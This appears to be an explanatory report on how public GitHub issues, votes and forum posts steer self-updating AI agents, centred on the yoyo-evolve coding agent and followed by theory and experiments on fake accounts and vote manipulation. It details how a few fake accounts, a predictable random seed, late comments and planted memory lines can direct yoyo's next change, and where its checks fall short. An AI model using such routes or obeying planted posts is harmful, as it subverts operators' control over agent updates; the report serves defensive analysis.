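# Public web feedback as a steering channel for self-updating AI agents

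## How public posts come to decide an agent's next change

An AI agent is a program in which a language model pursues a goal by using tools to read files, run commands and open web pages, and acts on the results. Most agents don't change until their developers release a new version. A self-updating agent decides when and how to change its own code, memory, skills or weights, and keeps the changes. Memory is stored text that the software loads into later sessions. A skill is a stored procedure, in text or code, that the agent reuses in later tasks. Weights are the numbers in the language model that are set during training. An update is any lasting change the agent makes to itself.

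A self-updating agent needs a way to choose its next change, and many research systems use test scores. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* describes coding agents that edit their own code and grow a tree of edited versions, favouring branches that do well on software engineering benchmarks. Wang, Piękos and colleagues also found that a version's score is a poor guide to how much further it can improve. Benchmarks also cover only what their designers thought to test.

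Listening to users is appealing because they notice other things. Tane (2026) argues in *Self-improving software is inevitable* that running software already produces the signals needed to improve it, including support tickets and reviews, and that the slow step is people carrying those signals back to the agents writing the code. Some projects have removed part of that step by letting the agent read what strangers post. Public feedback here means posts, comments, reactions and votes that anyone with an account can leave where the agent reads them. Steering means influencing which update the agent makes next. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of the field, Wen (2026) lists the quality of feedback among the field's central constraints. Operators have unusually little control over that quality when the feedback is public.

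### What counts as a self-updating agent

Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, set three conditions, and an agent has to meet all of them at once:

- **Directed change.** Some signal pushes the changes towards better performance. It can be a score, a written critique or simply the outcome of an action.
- **Persistence across sessions.** Later sessions go differently because of the change.
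- **Autonomous control.** The agent chooses when to change and what to change, and no person approves each step. Its designers may still set outer limits.

A chatbot that stores every conversation fails the first condition, because accumulating text has no direction. InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI tuned with human ratings, fails the third, because people ran the tuning. Voyager, an agent that writes itself reusable skills, meets all the conditions.

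Lin and colleagues then write the update as an equation:

θ(t+1) = f(θ(t), τ(t), r(t))

θ(t) is the complete state of the agent at step t. It has four parts: the model's weights; the text that shapes its reasoning, such as memory and standing instructions; its tools and skills; and the program structure that ties everything together. τ(t), the trajectory, is the record of what the agent observed and did during the step and how it turned out. r(t) is the feedback signal. The function f is the procedure that takes the old state, the record and the feedback and produces the new state.

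The parts of θ differ in how easily an operator can undo a change. Deleting a line of memory is simple, but a change to the weights spreads over a vast number of parameters, and Lin and colleagues say nobody can roll it back precisely. An operator could still restore a saved copy of the whole model.

In many systems, parts of f are inside θ, so an agent that rewrites its own code may also change how it chooses and judges its next update. A post that influences one update can then influence later ones, even if nobody reads the post again.

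### A working example

yoyo is a coding agent that edits its own source code in public, as the open-source project yoyo-evolve. It began on 28 February 2026 as about 200 lines in the programming language Rust. Its creator gave it a goal, which yoyo's *Who I Am* records: to become an open-source rival to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The project lives on GitHub, a site where programmers store code and talk about it. Anyone with a GitHub account can open an issue, a public thread that reports a bug or asks for a feature, and anyone can give an issue a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down.

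The design has changed several times. The description below follows version 0.1.7, from early April 2026, and a session script from late March.

A timer starts the script every hour, but the script normally quits unless eight hours have passed since the last regular session. *Grow Your Own Agent*, yoyo's guide for people who want to run a copy, estimates about three sessions a day, at three to eight dollars each with Anthropic's Claude Opus model. Setting up a copy means editing two text files and some account settings, so there is little technical barrier to running many such agents.

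yoyo fits the first two conditions easily. The Claude Code goal, the tests and the votes give its changes a direction, and the changes last because it commits them, that is, saves them to the project's permanent history. Control is a little less clear, since a timer sets the hour. But within a session the agent picks the tasks and no person signs off on them, and a timer looks like the kind of outer limit that Lin and colleagues allow. The weights stay fixed throughout. yoyo rents its language model from a provider and can change only what surrounds it: code, memory and some of its skills.

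### Which issues reach the agent

A selection rule determines which public feedback the agent sees or acts on. yoyo's rule has several stages, and votes matter in fewer of them than the project's front page suggests.

yoyo's *scripts/evolve.sh* fetches at most 15 open issues labelled as public suggestions. It does this before votes are counted, so an issue outside those 15 cannot be selected by votes, however many thumbs-up it has. A second script, *format_issues.py*, then sets aside issues where the agent commented last. It scores each remaining issue by subtracting thumbs-down from thumbs-up, then selects the highest-scoring issue and one more at random from the next ten. Issues from sponsors who have paid for priority skip these steps. They are selected whatever their score and do not count towards the limit of two.

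With a full queue, meaning at least eleven waiting issues from people who are not sponsors, the chances look like this.

| Position of the issue | Chance of reaching the agent, per draw |
|---|---|
| By a priority sponsor | Certain |
| Ranked 1st | Certain |
| Ranked 2nd to 11th | 1 in 10 |
| Ranked 12th or lower | None |
| Outside the 15 fetched | None |

Issues ranked second through eleventh all have the same chance of being chosen, so one in second place with forty net votes has no advantage over one in eleventh with none. Votes do affect which issues make the top eleven, and in a queue where most issues have only a handful of votes, a single thumbs-up can move an issue into that group.

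The random draw uses the day number as its seed, the starting value that fixes the result. Two sessions on the same day therefore pick the same position in the ranking, so an issue effectively gets one chance a day. If it stays in the middle band for a week, the agent has about a 52% chance (1 − 0.9⁷) of seeing it at least once. The seed also lets anyone who runs the published script work out which position will be picked tomorrow.

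First place is the only position that votes can guarantee, and a few accounts can be enough to secure it. Each account can upvote its favourite issue and downvote the leader, which shifts the gap by two. If the leader has a net score of six and a new issue has zero, four accounts can put the new issue on top. The script receives only the totals for each reaction, so it can't give a long-standing contributor more weight than an account created that morning.

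Issues with bad scores get buried only when other issues compete for the places, although the project calls the voters yoyo's "immune system" on its front page and promises that such issues get buried. The script has no minimum score, so if just two people who are not sponsors have issues waiting, both issues reach the agent, however many thumbs-down they have. A sponsor's issue gets through in any case, and a single five-dollar payment buys two weeks of that priority.

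Votes also apply only to the issue, not to the comments under it. For each issue it selects, the script copies the first 500 characters of the post and up to 200 characters from each of the last three comments. A stranger who comments late on a popular issue therefore reaches the agent through votes that other people gave to someone else's post.

### From an issue to a commit

The agent decides what to build in two model sessions. The first examines the code, runs the program and looks up rival products on the web. The second reads that assessment along with the selected issues, and writes the plan. Its instructions rank public issues sixth, behind such things as failed checks, the largest gap with Claude Code, bugs that yoyo found itself and yoyo's own backlog. For every issue it sees, it must still decide whether to implement it fully, implement part of it, or decline and explain why. Votes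 therefore do more to get an issue considered than to get it built. Still, one request for deeper code checking set a session's main work in April 2026, according to yoyo's journal.

When yoyo gets stuck, it can also open an issue asking people for help. Replies to that issue go into the planning prompt without a vote and rank fourth, so a single person's reply comes ahead of the winner of the public vote.

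Some safeguards apply to the incoming text and others to the outgoing code. Before the model reads an issue, the script removes HTML comments, which are invisible on the GitHub page but present in the raw text. It also places markers before and after each issue to show the model where the stranger's text begins and ends. The markers contain a long random number that changes each session, so an author cannot forge one in advance. A warning tells the model that issue text is untrusted, that it should work out what the person wants and write its own implementation, and that it must never run commands it finds there. The script adds the markers automatically and they are hard to get around, but the warning works only when the model follows it.

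On the way out, each task has to pass a series of checks:

- If the task touched a protected file, the script undoes it. The protected files include the session script, the selection script, the settings for automatic checks and the two documents that describe yoyo's identity and personality.
- The code must compile and pass the full set of tests.
- A further model session gets three minutes to judge whether the result matches the task. If it runs out of time or gives no clear verdict, the change stands.

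Protecting the session script is a sensible choice that keeps much of f, but not all of it, out of the agent's reach. Every model session, including the one that judges the work, runs on the yoyo program, which the script has just rebuilt with the new change. The list of protected files also omits the tests and the memory. An instruction forbids the agent to delete tests, but the check on protected files would not catch a deletion.

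yoyo's *Safety & Anti-Crash Guarantees* is candid about what the tests miss. It lists faulty logic that no test covers, slower performance and changes that make the program more annoying to use. For an agent that takes requests from strangers there is a larger omission. Tests check whether a change works. Whether it was worth making, whom it benefits and whether the people asking for it were who they seemed to be are outside their scope. A pointless feature with clean code passes.

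### From a discussion into every prompt

Public posts also reach the agent through GitHub Discussions, the site's general forum, and this route is less well guarded than the one through code. Every four hours, yoyo's *scripts/social.sh* starts a session in which the agent reads discussions, replies to people and sometimes starts a thread. If the agent thinks it has learned something about people, it adds a line to a memory file. *Social skill*, a published set of instructions for the same routine, specifies one sentence per insight, with the discussion number and the username of the person it came from.

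Once a day, another job condenses these lines, together with lessons the agent drew from its own coding sessions. It keeps recent entries in full and reduces older ones to themes. The software loads the resulting summary into every prompt, including those that assess the code and plan the next change. A forum remark can therefore influence decisions about code weeks later, even if nobody votes for it.

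The social session comes with the same kind of warning about untrusted text, and a check afterwards reverts changes to any file except the memory file. The check doesn't verify whether the new line in memory is true or whether somebody planted it. There is also no equivalent of the test suite, because nobody knows how to write a test for an insight about people. This seems the weaker of the two routes, although a bad line of memory does less immediate damage than a bad line of code and is easier to delete once someone has spotted it.

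Other agents follow a pattern like yoyo's. A Go package documented on pkg.go.dev also reads discussions, replies where useful and writes what it learned to memory. People play a similar role in Hope, a deployment of a self-developing agent called Ouroboros. According to the abstract carried by Daily Paper Cast, Hope has run for 161 days, and conversations with people expose faults and generate proposals while the agent decides which changes to pursue.

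### How the project has changed since

yoyo's pace has gone up and down. yoyo's first release ran every four hours but skipped half of those runs if it had no sponsors; the eight-hour gap came later. By 26 August 2026, day 179, the session labels in yoyo's release listing were about three hours apart, which would make roughly eight sessions a day if that pace held. More sessions give the agent more chances to act on a post and leave people less time to object before it does.

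The program has also grown a great deal. In mid-June, yoyo's project page listed more than 100,000 lines of code and over 3,800 tests, and it described the same net vote and route from discussions to memory. A separate process now lets the agent refine, create and retire its own skills, except for seven core ones it cannot change, which widens the part of θ open to change. Release 0.16.5 of yoagent, the library underneath yoyo, still described the project as one where agents write every commit and each commit must pass tests.

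### Three roles of a post

A post can act on a self-updating agent as information, a vote or an instruction. A bug report is information. It becomes part of τ, the record of what the agent observed, and changes what the agent takes to be true. A thumbs-up is a vote. It feeds into r, the feedback signal, and helps decide which other posts the agent sees. A post becomes an instruction when the agent obeys it, so that a stranger's text acts as part of f.

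Filtering is hard because one post can play all three roles. "The search command crashes on long file names, please fix it" is both a report and a request, and an agent that ignored every request would have no use for public feedback. Each defence is also specific to a role. yoyo's markers and warnings address instructions, but they don't protect against a politely worded false bug report or forty insincere votes.

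The first of four risks is organised manipulation. An attacker can run many accounts that pose as separate people, called Sybil accounts, and use them for feedback poisoning, which means giving dishonest ratings or comments so that a system learns what the attacker wants.

Hidden instructions are the second way a public post can decide an agent's next change. In an indirect prompt injection, someone places instructions in content that an agent reads, and the agent follows them although its operator never gave them. Researchers measure these attacks by attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker reaches the goal. For a self-updating agent, persistence, or whether an attack's effect outlasts the session, matters at least as much. Resetting an ordinary agent clears the damage, but Lin and colleagues, who ran attacks on a working system, stress that a self-updating agent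 can write the damage into its memory, tools or weights.

The third risk is popularity bias, the tendency of a selection rule to favour what is already visible or liked over what is better. Honest voters can produce it without an attacker.

The last of these is the agent-to-agent loop, in which agents learn from public text or votes that other agents produced. yoyo's selection script guards against some automated comments by ignoring accounts whose names end in GitHub's "[bot]" suffix when it checks whether a person has replied. It still counts an AI agent that posts from an ordinary account as a person.

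## What theory says about votes and feedback from strangers

A script that counts thumbs-up treats every account as a separate person. Computer scientists have studied since the early 2000s what happens when one person controls more than one account. Several of their proofs apply to public feedback almost unchanged, but others depend on conditions that a public forum doesn't meet.

### Telling accounts from people

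In 2002 Douceur, in *The Sybil Attack*, asked whether a computer on an open network can ever tell that two strangers really are two. The model favours the defender: every message arrives, nobody can jam the network and nobody can break the encryption. Without a trusted authority, a stranger still has only two ways to show that it is separate from the others. It can do something that one party could not do alone, such as solving a hard puzzle while the others solve theirs, or existing members can vouch for it. Douceur proved four limits on these methods:

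- An attacker with 500 times the resources of the weakest honest member can pass as 500 members.
- If the checks happen one after another, the attacker can reuse the same resources for each new account, and the number of fakes has no limit.
- If newcomers get in on the word of q existing members, then q dishonest members can let in as many fake accounts as they like.
- If honest members run their checks at different times, one attacker with minimal resources can collect vouchers from separate groups of them. With 100 honest members and three vouchers per newcomer, that yields 33 identities.

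An open system therefore needs participants with nearly equal resources, simultaneous checks across the whole system, and more members vouching for each newcomer than there are dishonest members. Douceur argued that no large system can meet these conditions. A public forum can't check everyone simultaneously because people sign up whenever they like.

The theorem doesn't apply if a central authority gives each person exactly one identity. GitHub is a central authority, but it does little to establish that different accounts belong to different people, so a project there is still subject to the theorem. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that Douceur offered no method for ensuring one identity per person, and that in practice somebody has to do it by hand or in person. Few people would go through such a check to report a bug.

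### The price of outvoting a crowd

Suppose an honest proposal has 40 net votes and a rival has none. If accounts can only upvote, the rival needs 41 fake accounts to take the lead. If each account can also downvote the honest proposal, as on GitHub, 21 are enough, because they raise the rival to 21 and lower the honest proposal to 19. Adding downvotes to keep bad ideas out therefore roughly halves the number of fake accounts needed to push one in. A forum with 10,000 visitors of whom 40 vote is as easy to capture as one with only 40 visitors, because visitors who don't vote don't affect the count.

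If accounts are free, a cleverer voting rule offers little help against people who vote more than once, according to the economics and computer science research reviewed in *Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations* (Conitzer and Yokoo, 2010). With two options, the best rule that gives nobody a reason to vote twice adopts an option if the vote is unanimous and otherwise flips a coin. If a hundred people want A and one wants B, A wins only half the time. With more than two options, the best rule picks two of them at random, ignoring the votes, and applies the same procedure to that pair.

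A voting rule can deter fake accounts if each account costs something. Conitzer and Yokoo describe a rule under which a tie gives each side a 50% chance of winning, and each vote of lead adds one percentage point to the leader's chance, up to certainty at a lead of 50. No extra vote is worth more than 1% of the prize, so if winning is worth $1,000 to an attacker, fake accounts lose money once they cost more than $10 each. The rule will sometimes pick the less popular option, but rarely when turnout is high and the lead is large. yoyo's random draw among middle-ranked issues limits the value of each vote in a similar way, but the top-ranked issue is guaranteed selection, so a single vote that decides first place can still be valuable.

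Another approach checks identities only after the vote, and only on the leading side. If proposal A leads proposal B, the organiser asks one more A voter than there are B voters to prove who they are, removes those who don't answer, and counts again. In the example, the rival's 41 accounts lead 40 honest ones, so the organiser checks all 41. The attacker can answer for only one of them, so the other 40 are removed and the honest proposal leads by 40 to 1. Checking two honest voters then confirms the result. This seems to suit a self-updating agent better than checking everybody, because most proposals never win. But it still needs people willing to show identification over a feature request, and it doesn't stop somebody from paying 41 real people to vote.

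### Mean and median

Some forums collect ratings on a scale. Suppose a forum has 100 honest ratings from 1 to 5, made up of 30 ones, 40 twos, 20 threes and 10 fours. The mean is 2.1, and the median, the middle rating in sorted order, is 2. An attacker then adds ratings of 5.

| Fake share of all ratings | Fake ratings added | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 2.1 | 2 |
| 20% | 25 | 2.7 | 2 |
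| 30% | 43 | 3.0 | 3 |
| 40% | 67 | 3.3 | 3 |
| 60% | 150 | 3.8 | 5 |

Even one fake rating shifts the mean. The median is more resistant: while the share of fakes, s, is below one half, it always falls on a rating that some honest person gave. If all the fakes are high, that rating is at the 0.5/(1 − s) quantile of the honest ratings, which is the 83rd percentile when 40% of ratings are fake. Once more than half are fake, the attacker can set the median to any rating.

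That protection works only if the share of fake ratings is limited, which a forum with free accounts can't guarantee. Conitzer and Yokoo note that one person with enough accounts can push either the average or the median practically anywhere. On a new issue with three honest ratings, four fake ones are enough. The median doesn't help with thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, because with only two possible values it is the same as a majority vote.

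### Weighting votes by reputation

A natural fix is to give trusted accounts more weight. In most reputation systems, users state how much they trust one another, and a formula uses the resulting network to score each account. The best-known formula of this kind is PageRank, which Google used to rank its early search results.

Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, showed that a large class of these formulas cannot work. The class is the symmetric ones, which, as Traupman explains, produce the same reputations if the accounts swap labels. Loiseau (2016), in *Network Economics*, states the result in its textbook form. No symmetric formula can stop a member from climbing the ranking by splitting into several accounts, even if the member may add only one. (A formula that gives everyone the same score escapes, but has no use.)

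The reason is easiest to see when the attacker can add enough accounts to copy the whole network, with one fake account for each real one. The copy includes a twin of the most trusted member. A formula that ignores names cannot score the twin lower than the original, so the attacker now controls an account tied for the highest score.

A forum that treats all accounts alike is symmetric by default. To avoid this symmetry, an operator has to name some accounts as trusted and measure trust outward from them. The max-flow method gives each link a capacity and scores an account by how much trust can flow to it from the trusted accounts. Trust can reach an attacker's fake accounts only through the attacker's own links, so no fake can score more than those links can carry. PathRank, which uses the best single path of trust from the trusted accounts, also stops fakes from gaining rank.

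Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, point out that Cheng and Friedman's definitions cover the score of each fake account but not the total. Suppose the trusted start can send three units of trust to an attacker, who passes it on to 100 fakes. Max-flow calculates each account's flow separately, so each fake scores three. No single fake scores higher than the attacker's original account, but together they have 300 units of voting weight. A selection rule that sums weighted votes would also need to cap the total trust passing through each account.

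Any rule that starts from trusted accounts also works against newcomers. Conitzer and Yokoo discuss excluding accounts connected to the trusted ones only through a few members, and they accept that some honest people will lose their vote. On a software project, a first-time visitor with a good bug report has no connections at all, yet is often the kind of person a public feedback channel should include.

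### Letting raters earn influence

Instead of asking who vouches for a rater, an operator can look at how useful the rater's past ratings were. Resnick and Sami, in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, summarise a method that they first published in 2007, the influence limiter. It works for a recommender, a system that predicts how much a particular user will like an item:

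1. A rater scores an item, and this shifts the prediction for the user.
2. The user later tries the item and rates it.
3. The software works out whether the rater's shift brought the prediction closer to the user's verdict, and adds or subtracts credit.
4. On the next item, the software scales down the rater's influence so that the worst possible harm is no larger than the credit so far plus a small allowance, c/n.

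Here n is the number of fake accounts the operator wants to withstand, and c is the total damage the operator will accept, in units of prediction error. Each account can do at most c/n more harm than good, so n of them together can do at most c. With c = 1 and n = 100, a new account starts with an allowance of 0.01. The guarantee needs no assumption about how many raters are honest.

To guard against fakes, the system mostly discards newcomers' early ratings, including honest ones. Resnick and Sami proved that the information lost from each genuine rater grows no faster than log(n/c). With c = 1, preparing for 10,000 fakes instead of 100 doubles that bound. They also proved that no other method with the same robustness can avoid a loss of this order, because a lucky guesser looks just like an informed rater until each has made many ratings. If the number of fakes has no limit, a robust system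 must discard all information from honest raters.

A self-updating agent needs this kind of bound on damage, one that works without identity checks, but the method would be hard to apply. It requires a trustworthy verdict on each item, which a film viewer supplies by watching the film. For an agent, somebody would have to judge whether each update was worth making, perhaps weeks later, and do so often enough for credit to build up. Many people who report bugs do so only once or twice, so they would never get past the starting allowance.

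The bound also covers net damage, so accurate reports can offset harmful ones. An account can earn credit with thirty accurate reports about colours and menus, then use it on one request that weakens a security setting. This offsetting assumes that all errors count in the same units, which is reasonable for film ratings but much less so for code. Resnick and Sami also acknowledge that they measure only the immediate effect of a rating, so an attacker may still gain by misleading later raters.

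A later result, *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems*, covers a community whose members repeatedly decide whether to deal with one another. The protocol limits the damage each malicious user can do. Its guarantee holds for every group of honest users at once, including groups with incompatible tastes, which makes it attractive for a project whose users want different things. But the limit is per user, so the total possible damage grows with the number of malicious accounts.

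### Rewarding agreement

When nobody can supply a verdict, rewarding raters for agreeing with one another fails as a substitute because it can give them a reason to lie. Loiseau shows this in a lecture. In one example, a product is equally likely to be good or poor, and customers have a good experience 85% of the time with a good product and 45% of the time with a poor one. After a customer has a bad experience, the chance that the product is good drops to 21%, but the next customer still has a 54% chance of a good experience. If the first customer earns points for agreeing with the next, they should therefore lie and report a good experience.

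The peer-prediction method fixes this by paying each rater according to how well their report predicts another rater's, given what was likely beforehand. Nobody then gains by lying if the others are honest, but nobody gains by deviating if everyone always reports "good", either. Loiseau considers it less likely that everyone will always report "good", which seems fair for strangers who can't talk to each other, but an organised group can agree to do it.

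Agreement means more when it comes from people who usually disagree. Community Notes, the system on the social network X in which volunteers rate corrections to posts, relies on this idea. Its core model treats each rating roughly as a sum:

rating ≈ average + rater's leniency + note's quality + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The software estimates all the terms from past ratings. If only one side likes a note, the viewpoint term accounts for the high ratings and the quality term stays low. A note scores well on quality only if raters with opposing viewpoints support it.

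A simplified version shows how this changes the number of fake accounts an attacker needs. It sorts voters into two camps by their past votes and scores each proposal by its net votes in whichever camp likes it less. If the honest proposal's 40 votes split evenly between the camps, it scores 20. With upvotes only, the rival needs 21 fake accounts in each camp to win, or 42 in all. If voters can also downvote, 21 in all are again enough. With ten in one camp and eleven in the other, all upvoting the rival and downvoting the honest proposal, the rival scores 10 and the honest proposal scores 9.

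So an attacker still needs about as many fake accounts. The extra protection comes from the voting history each fake now needs, but an attacker can get around this in several ways. Where votes are public, a script can copy a real member's votes until the software places the fake in the same camp. Blocking the honest proposal is easier than before, because 21 downvotes from one camp push it below zero, whereas a plain count would require 41. On a small forum, an attacker could have two sets of fakes vote against each other on dozens of trivial questions and then vote together on the one that matters.

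### When feedback comes back

All of these results assume that people's opinions exist before the system measures them. But a self-updating agent changes what people respond to. If it adds charts, it attracts people who like charts, and they ask for more charts.

The simplest model of such a loop is

r′ = a + b·r

where r is the support for some direction in this round and r′ is the support in the next. The term a is the support that would arrive whatever the agent did, and b is the fraction of current support that returns because the agent acted on it. If b is between 0 and 1, support settles where r′ equals r, at a/(1 − b). At b = 0.5 that is twice the outside support, and at b = 0.9 it is ten times as much. At b = 1 or above, support never settles and keeps growing.

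When b is close to 1, a small error in estimating it greatly changes the predicted amplification. Going from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the amplification from ten to twenty. Strong loops also take longer to reach their full effect. Support covers 90% of the distance to its final level in four rounds at b = 0.5 but takes 22 rounds at b = 0.9, so an operator who watches for a week could easily miss a strong loop.

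If an attacker casts a single burst of fake votes, the effect fades because only a fraction b of it survives each round. But one fake vote in every round raises the value of a permanently, and at b = 0.9 its effect builds up to that of ten votes. A line planted in the agent's memory can act the same way without the attacker having to come back.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, study a more general loop, in which a model's predictions change the data that it later trains on. Their example is a bank that charges risky borrowers more interest, which makes them more likely to default. The bank retrains on the new defaults, and the cycle repeats. They proved that retraining converges to a single stable point if

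ε < γ/β

The three quantities have precise meanings:

- ε is sensitivity. If two models differ by some distance, the data that they give rise to differ by at most ε times that distance.
- β is smoothness. It limits how quickly the slope of the loss, the penalty for errors, can change as the model or the data change.
- γ is strong convexity, the least curvature that the loss has anywhere. A higher γ means a sharper minimum, which the data cannot shift so easily.

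Each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ, which corresponds to b. Perdomo and colleagues showed that retraining can fail to converge if any one of the conditions fails. In one example, the outcome is 1 whenever the model predicts less than a half and 0 otherwise, so repeated retraining makes the prediction alternate between 1 and 0 forever. Something similar could happen to an agent whose users complain about whichever default setting it chooses.

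Convergence doesn't guarantee a good result, either. Another of their examples is a coin with a bias μ that leans further towards whatever the model predicts, with strength ε. Retraining settles at μ/(1 − ε), the same form as the loop equation. But the error is lowest at μ/(1 − 2ε), where the model exaggerates the bias and so makes the coin more predictable. By analogy, an agent that learns from approval may do better by changing its public's preferences than by serving them.

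A public forum breaks most of the conditions. The theory assumes that the same model always gets the same response, but forum users remember, leave and organise. The sensitivity condition requires that small changes get small reactions, but renaming a popular command can provoke a large one. The finite-data version of the theorem needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of features in the data, while an agent like yoyo sees a few issues per session. An agent that edits text and code also has no obvious measure of distance or curvature to put into the formula.

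*Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) drops the requirement that the loss be convex in the model's parameters, which neural networks don't satisfy, but makes a stronger assumption about sensitivity. The original condition is still the reference point. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, repeats that there is no guarantee without all three assumptions, and *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that retraining can diverge when εβ/γ exceeds 1.

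### When voters copy voters

Honest people can also mislead an agent even when its updates don't affect their feedback. The economists Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch explained how in 1992 with a model of information cascades. In the model, people choose one after another between two options. Each person has a private hint that is right more often than not, and sees earlier people's choices but not their hints.

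Suppose the hints are right 70% of the time. The first person follows their hint. The second does too, unless their hint conflicts with the first person's choice, in which case they flip a coin. If the first two choices match, they outweigh the third person's own hint, so the third person copies them. The fourth person learns nothing new from that choice and copies too, as does everyone afterwards. The first two people start a wrong cascade 19.5% of the time and a right one 59.5% of the time. In the remaining cases their choices cancel out and the process starts again, so about one crowd in four ends up wrong. If 100 people voted on their hints alone, the majority would be wrong far less than 0.1% of the time.

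A proposal with 40 votes may therefore reflect what only about two people know. This form of popularity bias also helps attackers, because two fake votes at the start may have as much effect as 21 or 41 later on. The same lack of information makes cascades fragile. Ohio State University's *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Exchange as Informational Cascades*, a set of lecture notes on the 1992 paper, stresses that a little new public information can overturn the consensus.

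Forum voters don't fit the model exactly. They can abstain, and they can write comments that reveal their reasons. Some vote without looking at the count, and those who suspect fake votes should give early votes less weight. These differences all weaken cascades, but measuring by how much requires experiments.

### Numbers that the proofs leave blank

Most of the defences above depend on what an account costs. The 21 fakes in the example cost $2.10 at ten cents each and $210 at ten dollars each, and an operator can't work out from a theorem which is closer to the real price. An attacker can also reuse the 21 accounts to vote on every later proposal, so the cost per captured update falls until somebody notices. Similarly, an operator can only find the value of b in the loop equation by observing a particular agent and its public over many rounds.

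It is even less clear how a language model weighs text against votes. The theorems about voting apply to a script that counts thumbs-up votes, because its rule is fixed and anyone can read it, but not to a model that reads the winning issues, their scores and their comments and then writes a plan. The model might follow the count, ignore it or lean towards the best-written post, and this could change from day to day. If it treats a comment saying that everybody wants a feature as evidence of demand, the attacker needs one account instead of 21.

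## Experiments on how visible votes shape later votes

In theory, honest voters can settle on the wrong option, but researchers can't tell from a single popular request whether this happened, because they don't know how the request would have fared with different early votes. Instead, they run the same vote several times in parallel, or add votes at random and observe how later votes change.

### The same songs in eight worlds

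In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) built a website, Music Lab, where 14,341 people could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the names of the songs and bands. The site divided the others among eight "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads in each world. The study defined a song's quality as its share of downloads among the visitors who saw no counts and so chose independently.

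In one version of the experiment, the site arranged the songs in a grid, in a new random order for each visitor. In the other, visitors to the eight worlds saw a single column with the most downloaded song at the top.

In both versions, downloads were more concentrated on a few songs in all eight worlds than among visitors who saw no counts. Success was also harder to predict, since the same song could do well in one world and poorly in another. Both effects were stronger with the ranked column. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

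Later downloads matched independent choices more closely than earlier ones did. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, split each world's downloads into an earlier and a later half and compared both with the choices of visitors who saw no counts. With the grid, the average correlation rose from 0.63 in the earlier half to 0.77 in the later half. With the ranked column, it rose only from 0.58 to 0.66. The match improved in 15 of the 16 worlds, so people tended to correct early herding when a world had a few hundred visitors. A self-updating agent that runs several times a day may act on a request's first few votes, before much correction can happen.

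### One random vote

Muchnik, Aral and Taylor tested how much a single early vote matters in *Social influence bias* (2013). They worked with a news site they could not name, where readers vote on comments. Over five months, they randomly selected some new comments to receive an up-vote and others a down-vote. Smithsonian Magazine's *Science Shows How Reddit Users Are Like Sheep* reports that 4,049 comments received an up-vote from the experiment, 1,942 received a down-vote and 95,290 received neither.

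The next reader was 32% more likely to up-vote a comment that had received the extra up-vote, and such comments ended with scores 25% higher on average, according to MIT News. The site didn't sort comments by popularity (*Meta*, a post about the paper on the forum LessWrong), so the extra vote can't have worked by moving a comment up the page. It could have attracted more generous voters, but Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, reports little evidence of that and concludes that at least some readers changed their opinion.

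Visible down-votes, by contrast, led some readers to vote the comment down and others to vote it up, apparently to correct an unfair score, and the two reactions cancelled out.

Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, ran a similar experiment on Reddit, a much larger forum that does rank by votes. Between September 2013 and January 2014, their program gave an up-vote, a down-vote or nothing to 93,019 posts and 96,486 comments. The program recorded the scores four days later, and Glenski and Weninger subtracted their own vote.

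| What received the vote | Effect of one up-vote on the average final score | Effect of one down-vote |
|---|---|---|
| Comments on the news site | +25% | No net change |
| Posts on Reddit | +11% | −5% |
| Comments on Reddit | No significant change | −37% |

The extra up-vote also made a Reddit post about 25% more likely to reach 2,000 points. At least half of all posts finished with two points or fewer, so the average effect comes mostly from the small number that scored highly.

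Glenski and Weninger attribute the effect on posts largely to ranking. One more point moves a post up the page, where more people see it, and since most votes on Reddit are up-votes, the post tends to gain more points. Ranking probably explains the damage to comments too. Reddit shows only the top 200 comments by default, so in a long thread one down-vote may be enough to hide a comment, and readers who don't see it can't correct its score. A project that hides badly rated requests would also prevent readers from correcting those ratings.

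These percentages matter more to a large project than a small one. On an issue that would otherwise get four votes, a rise of 11% to 25% adds at most one vote, no more than the fake vote that caused it. On an issue that would otherwise get 200 votes, it would add 22 to 50. However, the estimates come from big news and discussion sites, and nobody in these experiments added votes to requests for software changes.

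Approval of one post doesn't seem to help its author's later posts. In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026) gave paid Reddit awards to randomly chosen users in 2025 and early 2026 and compared these users with others who got none. The experiment included 2,442 people. The awards did not make recipients more active, and their later contributions attracted no more votes or replies than those of the other users.

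### Why bought stars changed so little

On GitHub, a star is a public bookmark that many developers read as a sign of quality. In *Social Proof is in the Pudding*, Shen, Sood and Weitzel (2026) randomly chose 100 of 622 Python packages (reusable pieces of code) newly listed in Python's official index in April 2023 to receive stars. Acquaintances starred all 100, adding about 20 stars to each. For 25 of them, the researchers also bought 50 stars each from an online shop. The typical package in the comparison group had no stars.

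The stars had no detectable effect on downloads at any check up to October. They attracted no further stars, and developers copied the code, proposed changes and opened issues no more often than before. Only 25 packages received bought stars, so a moderate effect could have gone undetected.

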